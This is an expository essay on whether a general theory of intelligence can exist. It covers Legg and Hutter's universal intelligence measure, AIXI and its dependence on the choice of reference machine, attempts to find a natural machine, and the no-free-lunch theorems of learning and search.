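# Can There Be a General Theory of Intelligence?

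## What would count as a general theory of intelligence?

Psychologists study intelligence in people, mostly through tests. Biologists study it in animals, and computer scientists try to build it. These fields do not share a theory of intelligence. A general theory would be one set of concepts and laws that applies to every intelligent system, whatever it is made of and whatever it does, much as the laws of thermodynamics apply to both steam engines and refrigerators. No such theory is generally accepted. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) finds "many definitions of general intelligence, but no plausible theory of it". Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever develop one.

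### Agents, environments and scores

A common starting point is the definition that the computer scientists Legg and Hutter drew from those of earlier experts in *Universal Intelligence* (2007): "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment also gives the agent a reward, which is a number indicating how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter use a number because it needs no language. A trainer can't explain a goal to a crow in words, for example, but can give it food when it does the right thing.

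Their example is a gambling game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be zero, one or two heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings, a dollar or nothing, are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, "two" wins 64% of rounds and "one" only 32%. An intelligent player would eventually notice this and switch.

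The same scheme fits a chess engine, a crow and a language model (a program trained on a vast body of writing to continue a text, which lets it answer questions or write code). The engine receives a position, chooses a move and scores by winning. The crow sees and hears, acts by flying and pecking, and scores by getting food. The language model receives text and produces text, and its score may be a user's approval or a correct answer. Fitting the scheme to all three does not yet explain any of them, and Legg and Hutter are clear that it leaves open how the agent works.

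### A general system, a general measure, a general theory

People call systems, measures and theories of intelligence "general", and confusing these three uses causes a good deal of misunderstanding. A general system can do many kinds of task. A general measure can be used to score any system. A general theory explains, with one set of laws, how intelligent systems achieve what they do.

Each can exist without the others. Language models are broadly capable systems that nobody understands well: their makers know the training procedure in detail and still have to test a new model to find out what it can do. (Human beings are the older example. People crossed oceans and did algebra long before there was any psychology.)

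Measures without theories are just as common. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) observed that a child's ability to repeat back a long string of digits correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities, yet the same test is trivial for a very limited computer. He could see why the test breaks down because he knew something about computers, not because of anything in the score.

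A general theory of intelligence needs neither a single score nor a working system. Aerodynamics, for example, covers both sparrows and airliners without ranking them by flying ability. *How Intelligible is Intelligence?* (Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár, 2010) describes learning algorithms that fit in a hundred lines of code and that, given infinite computing power and unlimited data, would come to predict any source of data at least as well as any computable method. These algorithms amount to a theory of a perfectly general learner, even though no physical computer could run them.

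*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's standard to judge whether a measure of intelligence could be part of a theory. Carnap held that a good scientific concept should be both exact and fruitful, meaning useful for stating many general laws. For example, the everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that was more useful to zoology. A precise formula for intelligence could still fail to be fruitful, because that depends on the laws that researchers later manage to state with it.

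### What a system does and how it does it

An extensional characterisation describes a system only by its inputs and outputs, while an intensional one describes the procedure that turns inputs into outputs. *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, by the psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (1994), retells an example from the vision scientist David Marr that shows the difference. A cash register adds, and any mechanism will do if it respects the properties of addition, such as that the order of the items makes no difference and that adding zero changes nothing. "It adds" is therefore an extensional description of the register, whereas "it works from the rightmost digit and carries" is an intensional one. Two registers could use different procedures and still print the same bill.

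Legg and Hutter deliberately chose an extensional definition, which judges a system by its behavior. McCarthy wanted a definition based on the procedures that produce the behavior. He called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", but he thought no solid definition independent of human intelligence existed yet, because researchers could not say in general which procedures to call intelligent. He illustrated this with chess engines, which play at grandmaster level with a narrower set of mechanisms than a human player has and compensate with enormous amounts of calculation. An engine and a grandmaster are the same kind of thing if judged only by their moves, but not if judged by their procedures.

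Two further terms, "task-relative" and "system-dependent", are easy to confuse. A claim is task-relative if it is true only relative to a stated set of tasks, or a weighting of them. For example, a crow is more intelligent than a chess engine if the task is getting a grub out of a crevice, but not if the task is playing chess. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) makes the point with rats, which can outdo people at mazes, and concludes that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". A theory is system-dependent if it holds for one kind of system, such as brains or transformer networks (the design behind most language models), but not for others.

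Either of these claims can be true without the other. A law that gave the minimum number of trial runs any learner needs for a given class of mazes would depend on the task but hold for every system, whether rat or program. A formula for how the errors of transformer networks fall as the networks grow might be the same for chess notation as for French, but it would not apply to crows. So even if someone proved that minds can't be ranked without first choosing the tasks, crows and language models might still work on common principles. If they were found to work on quite different principles, a single test might still measure both fairly.

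System-dependence is the harder of the two to detect because there are so few systems to compare. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) treats human intelligence as the only available example of general intelligence, so a theorist can easily mistake an accidental feature of human intelligence for a law. The paper proposes keeping a requirement only if a system without it would fail across some non-trivial class of domains. This filter is sensible, but theorists still have to apply it by argument, since most of the systems that would test it do not exist.

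### Four possible answers

The positions that people take, or could take, come to roughly these:

1. One quantitative theory covers everything. The chess engine, the crow and the language model are special cases of the same laws. *A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) aims at something this broad: it describes intelligence as the resolution of uncertainty producing a result or goal, and treats it as a fundamental property of all systems.
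2. One theory covers every system, with the tasks as a parameter. It predicts nothing about the crow until someone fills in what the crow has to do.
3. Separate kinds of system need separate theories. There might be a rigorous theory of bird brains and a rigorous theory of transformer networks, with little in common.
4. There is no theory beyond a catalogue of abilities. Researchers can list what each system does, and the list never condenses into laws.

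The line between the first answer and the second is hard to draw. A theory presented as covering everything may contain a weighting of tasks that its author chose. Such a theory still has a task parameter, which the author has already set.

### Turing machines and the length of programs

Anyone who hopes for a general theory of intelligence can point to computation, which once looked just as miscellaneous. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device with a long tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. As far as anyone knows, every procedure that a person can spell out exactly will run on some machine of this kind. Turing also showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can imitate any other step by step, given a description of that machine and its input on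 the tape. An ordinary laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

The theory of what machines can compute in principle doesn't cover how much time, memory and code one machine needs to imitate another, so Salamon and colleagues call it only a partial account of why general-purpose computers are practical. The same gap exists for intelligence, because a method that works in principle may be unworkable on any real hardware.

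Universal machines also supply a definition of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a program of a line or two can print it. A string of a million binary digits from coin tosses is much shorter, but almost certainly no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself, so it is far more complex. Most strings are like this because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Among binary strings of any given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string.

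The lengths depend on which universal machine, called the reference machine, runs the programs. Legg and Hutter explain that the dependence is small, because a second machine can always run a program that imitates the first. Changing machines therefore adds at most the length of that imitator, which is the same for every string. This addition hardly matters for long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones. A worse drawback is that no procedure can compute the complexity of every string. Legg and Hutter still base their formula for intelligence on complexity, giving simpler environments more weight.

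### McCarthy's physics and the Swiss army knife

Description length also helps frame the oldest disagreement on this subject, which is whether a mind is like the trillion zeros, large but with a short recipe, or more like a telephone directory. Salamon and colleagues use the directory comparison, noting that no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. They call the question the "intelligibility of intelligence", meaning how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, and they think that forecasts about AI depend on it.

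They place McCarthy at one end. He guessed that a machine as capable as a person could take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the new ideas coming before the engineering. They take him to mean that a compact theory, comparable to special relativity, could capture the critical parts of intelligence. The joke doesn't quite imply that, since a field that needs an Einstein lacks ideas, but the missing ideas could turn out to be many and untidy. Other remarks of his do fit that reading better. In an essay preserved in the SAILDART archive (1973), he complained of slow progress in the theory of AI and compared it with genetics before the DNA breakthrough. But when his interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) brought up his interest in a general science of intelligence, he answered, "I can't say that I got very far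 with that." In his own introduction to the field, from the same year, he answered "No" to the question of whether intelligence is a single thing, and wrote that it involves many mechanisms, some understood and some not. A compact theory might still cover several mechanisms, but he was hardly promising a single principle.

Cosmides and Tooby are at the other end. They describe the human mind as "probably more like a Swiss army knife than an all-purpose blade". Their best-known argument starts from a cartoon about a spray called Stoppit, which stops dripping taps, crying babies and charging elephants. They argue that a general-purpose mind is no more feasible than the spray, because success means something different in each domain. A good lunch has little in common with a good mate or a good brother, so no single test identifies all three.

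Legg and Hutter's scheme avoids this problem by making the score part of the environment. That works for a chess program, because a programmer has decided that winning counts. Nobody has made that decision for a wild crow, so something inside the crow has to make grubs attractive and hawks alarming. Legg and Hutter concede that people's rewards and pains also arise internally. The Stoppit argument therefore gives good reason to expect specialised machinery for judging outcomes in any evolved animal, but much less reason to think that the learning which follows must be specialised too.

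Cosmides and Tooby have other arguments for that. One is that the number of possibilities explodes as a system becomes more general, so an animal without built-in hints could never decide anything in time. Another is that there are facts no individual could learn. Some plant toxins that an adult's liver handles easily can harm an embryo, and no woman could discover which ones from her own experience. On their account, natural selection produced the food aversions of early pregnancy in response to such toxins over thousands of generations. This argument is strong against a blank learner with one lifetime of experience, but weaker against a language model, which learns from the records of millions of lifetimes.

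Cosmides and Tooby also infer from experiments that people have reasoning circuits specialised for catching cheats. When people are given the rule "if a person is a Leo, then that person is brave" and asked whom to check for violations, fewer than one in ten correctly pick Leos and cowards. When the rule instead allows only people with tattooed faces to eat cassava root, 70 to 90% correctly pick the people eating cassava and the people without tattoos. The two rules have the same logical form, but anyone who breaks the second is cheating by taking a benefit without meeting its condition. Even if Cosmides and Tooby are right, this is a finding about human minds, and it cannot settle how a mind with a different history would have to work.

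Cosmides and Tooby also want theory, and complain that psychology has too little of it. They want researchers to study bats, spiders and people by the same method: state the problem that the animal's ancestors had to solve, work out what any mechanism that solves it must be like, and then look for the mechanism. They argue that knowledge of neurons alone is not enough, because the same basic tissue supports the different mental programs of millions of species. Their approach is closer to one theory with the tasks as a parameter than to a catalogue of tricks, which puts them nearer to McCarthy than the 2010 contrast suggests.

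## Can one formula score every possible agent?

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence into an equation that gives every possible agent a number between 0 and 1, which they call its universal intelligence. If the equation does what they hoped, the crow, the chess engine and the language model all have a place on one scale, and nobody has to choose the tasks first. It reads:

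Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. The sum runs over every computable environment μ, that is, every environment a computer program could simulate. An environment may involve chance if a program can calculate the odds. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity on the reference machine, measured in bits.

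### Rewards and weights

An agent may have an endless future, and endless rewards can add up to infinity, which makes totals impossible to compare. The usual solution is discounting, which counts later rewards for less, but the discount rate is a matter of taste. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36. After 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. A discount rate would settle which agent is better, but Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without a parameter that someone has to choose. So they admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. Each environment's designer then decides how much early success counts, and the limit keeps any single environment from dominating the overall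 score.

The environments also need weights, which cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Even over a finite set, equal weights can leave every learner with the same average score, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. In the formula, each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for about a thousandth as much. No program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights to at most 1.

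Legg and Hutter justify the halving by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers and would make the next one 58. The razor can fail in particular cases. In one of their examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" Answering yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player is saying yes every time, but this time the stranger shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they want the score to favour the sensible player on average.

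*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Even someone who accepts the razor could object to this use of it, because the razor is advice about which hypothesis to believe, and the formula uses it to set how much an environment matters. One can agree that the simpler account of a crow's forest is more likely to be true and still think that coping with a forest matters more than coping with a coin game. But the forest would take a far longer program to simulate, so it counts for almost nothing in the score.

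The weight of each environment depends only on the length of its shortest description, not on how hard it is to do well in. An environment with very intricate rules could still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The formula ranks basic agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random does badly in almost every environment. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does superbly at chess, but chess is a single environment with a small weight, and in others Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns. It therefore ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation. That learner ranks below one that also takes account of the previous round, and both rank below a version that also plans two rounds ahead. Only this last version will reliably climb a playground slide to enjoy the ride down, because the climb brings no immediate reward. Legg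 and Hutter do not know where humans would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they accept that some learning algorithms might score higher.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The weights come from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every program that could be producing it. Each program starts with a weight that halves with each additional bit of its length. Programs that contradict the data drop out, and the prediction is a weighted vote of those that remain. If the sequence follows a computable rule, the total number of wrong predictions, even over an infinite future, is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that rule. The two usual ways of defining the starting weights agree only up to a constant factor, as *Solomonoff Induction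 and Singular Integrals* (2026) explains, but such factors do little harm to prediction.

Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting and called the resulting agent AIXI. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) gives its rule in full. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K). After each round, it raises the weight of the environments that predicted what it just saw and lowers the weight of the others. To choose an action, it considers everything that might happen at each step until the end of its lifetime, and its best response each time. It averages each plan's total reward over all its hypotheses, takes the first step of the best plan, and then recalculates. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the best plan includes trying something new whenever the knowledge gained is likely to lead to more reward later.

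No agent scores higher than AIXI on the same reference machine, because AIXI maximises exactly the quantity that the formula measures. That quantity is an average, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, notes that AIXI doesn't earn the highest reward in every individual environment. An agent that starts with relevant knowledge can easily beat it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses the example of a self-driving car. AIXI would have to learn about traffic from nothing and would be unsafe to ride with while it learned. Google's driving software would do better on the road, though worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

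### What being uncomputable costs

Nobody can build AIXI or compute an agent's exact score, because both depend on K, which is uncomputable. A tester who has found a short program for an environment generally cannot be sure that no shorter one exists, and a shorter one would raise that environment's weight. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their measure with the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a battery of tests and treat a sequence that passes them as random for practical purposes.

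They suggest testing intelligence similarly, by generating environment programs at random, or working through them from the shortest upwards, and adding up the agent's weighted results. With the second method, the tester has to reset the agent's memory between environments so that the agent can't learn their order. Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation of the measure in 2013. Any such test covers a finite sample of environments and has to use an actual programming language, which serves as the reference machine.

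Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Their version of the measure uses discounting, so rewards far in the future hardly count. A program could therefore store AIXI's first thousand or million moves, for every possible history, in a gigantic table and act arbitrarily afterwards. The table exists mathematically, but nobody knows how to work out its entries. Whether it would be intelligent depends on whether minds can be judged by behaviour alone.

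Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also describes AIXItl, a bounded version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per round. Each program outputs an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl follows the program with the highest estimate among those it has proved never overestimate. The work per round grows like t × 2^l. For programs of 300 bits, about 37 typed characters, 2^l exceeds the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Genewein and colleagues mention other computable versions, including one whose prior favours fast programs as well as short ones, and they call these impractical too.

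Some definitions make working with limited resources part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter reject this, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They treat efficiency as a separate virtue. That seems right for a measure, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a theory. The agent at the top of the scale uses a method that no physical system could use, so the formula does little to explain how a crow manages with the brain it has.

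AIXI's hypotheses also exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or a second AIXI, because they cover only computable environments and AIXI is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a version of the theory for agents that are part of the world they predict, and Genewein and colleagues regard it as an answer to this problem.

### How a change of machine reverses a ranking

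So far, this assumes one fixed reference machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant number of bits, c, which is the same for every object. This is the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity.

In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is in the exponent, so adding c bits to K divides the weight by 2^c. Ten extra bits divide it by 1,024, and twenty divide it by more than a million.

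A toy case with three environments shows how this affects a ranking. The environments have complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on the first machine, and 3, 2 and 1 bits on the second.

| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores 0.125 and B scores 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed. The invariance theorem still holds, since no complexity has changed by more than 2 bits and no score by more than a factor of 4. The theorem limits how much the scores can change, but the ranking can reverse well within that limit.

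The choice of machine is less of a problem for prediction. A predictor that starts with unsuitable weights keeps receiving data, and the data eventually outweigh them. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of mistakes to an infinite run of predictions. A score is calculated with the machine's initial weights, and no later data correct them.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, and suggested limiting the choice to simple machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would have only a minor effect for highly intelligent agents, but they gave no proof.

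### Priors that ruin AIXI

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter looked at how bad a universal prior could be. Their main tool is to start with the weights that any universal machine supplies, pick one computable environment, and shift any fraction of the total weight less than 1 to it. Every environment still has some weight, so the result is still a legitimate universal prior.

Leike and Hutter used this tool to build what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be made for any computable policy, even a silly one such as always pressing the left-hand button. The prior puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call this outcome hell. An AIXI with this prior expects almost no reward from deviating, so it keeps pressing the button. It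 never finds out that it was wrong, because this environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions as long as it follows the policy. If the weights leave about 1% for the ordinary mixture, AIXI abandons the policy only when it expects the policy to yield less than about 1% of the maximum reward.

In one of their examples, an agent guesses the digits of a binary sequence. A dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third digit right, earning an average of 1/3, although tossing a coin would earn 1/2. This doesn't happen if AIXI cares only about the next reward, because the threat of a bad future then doesn't affect its choices. Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

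The choice of machine can greatly change an agent's intelligence score. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value when the score uses another. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the highest value on a suitably chosen machine. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which every policy gets the same score. This machine uses the opening digits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. Every scrambling carries the same weight, so on average the agent's choices make no difference.

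A small change to the prior can rig the score. Suppose a prior puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which the first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that one action. The distortion is absurd, but it only divides the weight of every other environment by a thousand, which is equivalent to making each one's description about ten bits longer.

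Defenders of AIXI used to have another argument for its optimality, one that did not depend on weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes this as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy meets it. Given any two policies that act differently at some point, one can write a simple environment that leads up to that point, then rewards the first policy forever and the second never. No policy can therefore do at least as well as a different one in every computable environment, so Pareto optimality gives no way to rank agents without choosing weights.

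One kind of guarantee does not depend on the machine. An agent called BayesExp is roughly AIXI with extra exploration, and its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter are unenthusiastic about this as a standard of intelligence. It compares the agent with the best it can still do from where it is, so an agent can meet it by entering a trap from which nothing better is possible. BayesExp also has to try actions that by its own estimate are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Hutter invented AIXI, but he and Leike conclude that it is "a relative theory of intelligence", relative to the choice of machine.

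### The search for a natural machine

Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural. The obvious response is to choose a natural machine instead, but it is hard to define "natural" without relying on taste.

Müller (2010) made the most serious attempt in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. He starts with a string of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, the chance that a randomly generated program prints this string is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print the string when given the program "0", and run the rest of any program beginning with "1" on the ordinary machine. This second machine is also universal, but the chance that a random program prints the string on it is more than 1/2.

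Müller noticed that the contrived machine needs only one extra digit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs all million digits to imitate the contrived one. So he imagined a random walk among all universal machines. Each step feeds the current machine a random digit and moves to whichever machine it is then imitating. If the walk settled into a steady pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is, without anyone having to choose anything.

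The walk doesn't settle. Müller showed this by constructing an endless chain of universal machines, each very likely to pass the walk on to a slightly modified copy of itself, which he compares to a computer virus. A walk that starts on the chain has a better than 28% chance of following it forever. The walk does settle within some restricted families of machines, but somebody has to choose the family.

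Müller also gives a more general reason for pessimism, which is that relabelling the outputs of any supposedly natural family of machines gives another family with an equal claim to being natural. He proved this for his own construction and argues that every other attempt will run into the same problem. A similar choice arises in measuring the complexity of the state of a box of gas, where one could list the particles' positions and then their velocities, or the reverse. A short program can convert either format into the other, and nothing in the theory of computation makes one of them correct.

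Even the fair coin tosses in the definition can be replaced. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that a biased coin, or almost any other computable source of random digits, yields the same family of priors when paired with suitable machines. So fair digits, even if they seem to express pure ignorance, don't give the weights a neutral foundation.

A more modest proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that we would still have to choose the standard machine. The ten-bit example above suggests that this rule would also leave much room for manipulating the scores.

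### Recent replies

Current defenders do not claim to have solved this problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI "a clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence", and the need to choose a reference machine is a large part of why it is only "nearly" parameter-free. The paper also generalises AIXI so that the agent can pursue goals other than reward, which gives a designer one more thing to choose.

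Genewein and colleagues describe the prior as "not an arbitrary choice", since it follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory. That is a fair defence of preferring short programs, but it does not determine which machine to use. Elsewhere they concede that the choice of machine, often thought irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. They argue that training a large language model can be seen as a limited approximation of the universal predictor that improves with scale. This may well be a good way to build a useful system, but it does not provide a neutral way to score agents, because the prior now depends on what people found interesting enough to record.

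They also answer the complaint that "all computable tasks" is too broad a set. They say one could restrict it to tasks of present and future human interest, but a hard restriction would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees. As the range of tasks widens, AIXI will eventually overtake any more specialised method, provided both have had the same data. They do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally in their report.

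Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, instead chooses the reference machine openly. He uses language models, with prompts in plain English as the programs. The length of a program is measured in bits, by how improbable its words are under the model. He also replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a computable relative that Leonid Levin proposed, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore has a complexity of 30 bits. The test is to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A bare Turing machine would need a long program to produce this sequence, while a language model needs just a phrase about Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

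Twelve language models took the test. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine, 51 items passed all the checks, and an item's measured difficulty predicted failure well (a rank correlation of −0.79 with success). Hernández-Orallo repeated the exercise with two other small models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4, a rare practical trial of changing the reference machine. The hardest item measured 380 bits on Qwen3-14B, but no item could be certified above 190 bits on either of the other two.

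The rankings varied less between machines than the scores did. When models are ranked by the difficulty at which their fitted success rate falls to two thirds, the same six lead on all three machines and the same two come last. Some adjacent models swap places. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches 69 bits to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 59 on Qwen3-14B, but on Phi-4 it reaches 59 to Flash-Lite's 71. The batteries differ between machines (only 38 items passed on Phi-4), so some of this may be noise. All three machines are language models trained on human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a very different machine would rank the same systems. Hernández-Orallo lists the bias towards English and Western culture as a limitation, and claims to have dealt with the subjectivity only in part.

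Universal intelligence therefore belongs with the second of the four answers, one theory with the tasks as a parameter, and the choice of reference machine sets that parameter. Once the machine is fixed, an agent's score does not depend on how other agents perform, whereas an IQ compares a person with a population. Wide gaps in ability will probably show up on any machine that people would find reasonable, but this is a hope supported by modest evidence, and no theorem proves it. When two agents have different strengths, as the crow and the chess engine do, the theory of computation does not determine which ranks higher.

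## Do mathematical theorems rule out a general method of learning?

The no-free-lunch theorems are one reason not to give all environments equal weight. People often cite them as proof that no way of learning is better than any other. The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, and Legg later proved that powerful predictors have to be complicated. People disagree about how much of this mathematics applies to the world learners live in, though nobody disputes the mathematics itself.

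### Three crevices and eight arrangements

Suppose a crow knows of three crevices in a tree, each of which may or may not hold a grub. That makes eight possible arrangements. (A mathematician would call each arrangement a Boolean function on three points, meaning a rule that gives each point a 1 or a 0.) The crow looks into crevices 1 and 2 and then guesses about crevice 3. Here is how two opposite rules do, with 1 standing for a grub:

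| Crevice 1 | Crevice 2 | Crevice 3 | "Same as crevice 2" | "Opposite of crevice 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight arrangements, and no other rule can do better. Whatever the crow has seen in the first two crevices, exactly two arrangements still fit, and they differ only in the third, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other.

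In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) describe a version in which someone tries to predict, on three successive mornings, whether breakfast will be tasty. A prediction method specifies a guess for each of the seven records the person might have so far (no mornings yet, one tasty morning, and so on), so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible methods. Each method predicts all three mornings correctly in exactly one of the eight possible histories. It makes one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last one.

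The general theorem concerns supervised learning, in which a learner receives labelled examples and has to label new cases. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of it in the 1990s. In the notation of Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, it reads:

E(Φ | d, A) = E(Φ | d, B)

Here d is the training data, A and B are any two learning methods, and Φ is the error measured only on cases outside d, because a learner could memorise the cases in d. The average gives equal weight to every possible way of labelling the cases.

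Wolpert illustrates this with two scientists who have the same set of learning methods. One holds back part of the data, tests each method on it and adopts the one that does best, a procedure called cross-validation. The other runs the same tests but adopts the one that does worst. The two scientists do equally well when averaged over all possible labellings. Wolpert admits that it is hard to produce real cases in which adopting the worst method works better, or to imagine any scientist preferring to do so.

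### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a companion result about search. The task is to find a low (or high) value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time. There are finitely many points and finitely many possible values, so there are finitely many functions. A search algorithm is any rule that takes the points checked so far, with their values, and picks a new point. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

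Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

The sum runs over every possible function f, m is the number of points checked, and d is the list of values found. Each list of values therefore occurs as often under one algorithm as under the other, so any score based on the values has the same average for both.

The crow's tree illustrates this as well. Suppose the crow has time to check two crevices, choosing the second after seeing what is in the first. Whatever plan it follows, it finds nothing in two of the eight arrangements and at least one grub in the other six. Similarly, averaged equally over all possible landscapes, an algorithm that always climbs is no better at finding the top of a hill than one that always descends.

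### What equal weights assume

Giving the eight arrangements equal weight amounts to tossing a fair coin for each crevice. The third toss is independent of the first two, so the calculation assumes that nothing the crow has seen bears on what it hasn't. All learners therefore do equally well. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, called this a universe "in which learning is impossible".

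Now suppose that grubs hatch in clusters, so that "all three" and "none" each have a 40% chance and the other six arrangements share the remaining 20%. The rule "same as crevice 2" is now right about 87% of the time and "opposite of crevice 2" about 13%. Each figure is the sum of the probabilities of the arrangements in which the rule succeeds. Wolpert and Macready proved that the performance of any search algorithm is a similar sum, over all problems f, of the probability P(f) times a term that depends only on what the algorithm does when it faces f. An algorithm therefore does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets.

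Wolpert says he uses the uniform distribution as a tool and isn't recommending it as a belief. But he and Macready warn that the theorems still matter even though the real world has structure, because knowing that some structure exists doesn't tell you which algorithm to use. In a wood where grubs avoid one another, for example, the crow should use the opposite rule. Wolpert also proved that all algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible distributions P(f), again weighted equally.

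Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this last step achieves much, because one can ask the same question about the weights on distributions as about the weights on arrangements. They also object that Wolpert asks the users of an algorithm to justify departing from uniform weights when he has given no good reason for using them. This objection seems right. But Wolpert and Macready's warning still holds, because "the world has patterns" is too vague to favour any particular method.

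An average can also hide real differences. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and do slightly worse on many. Their averages would be equal, but anyone worried about disasters would prefer the first.

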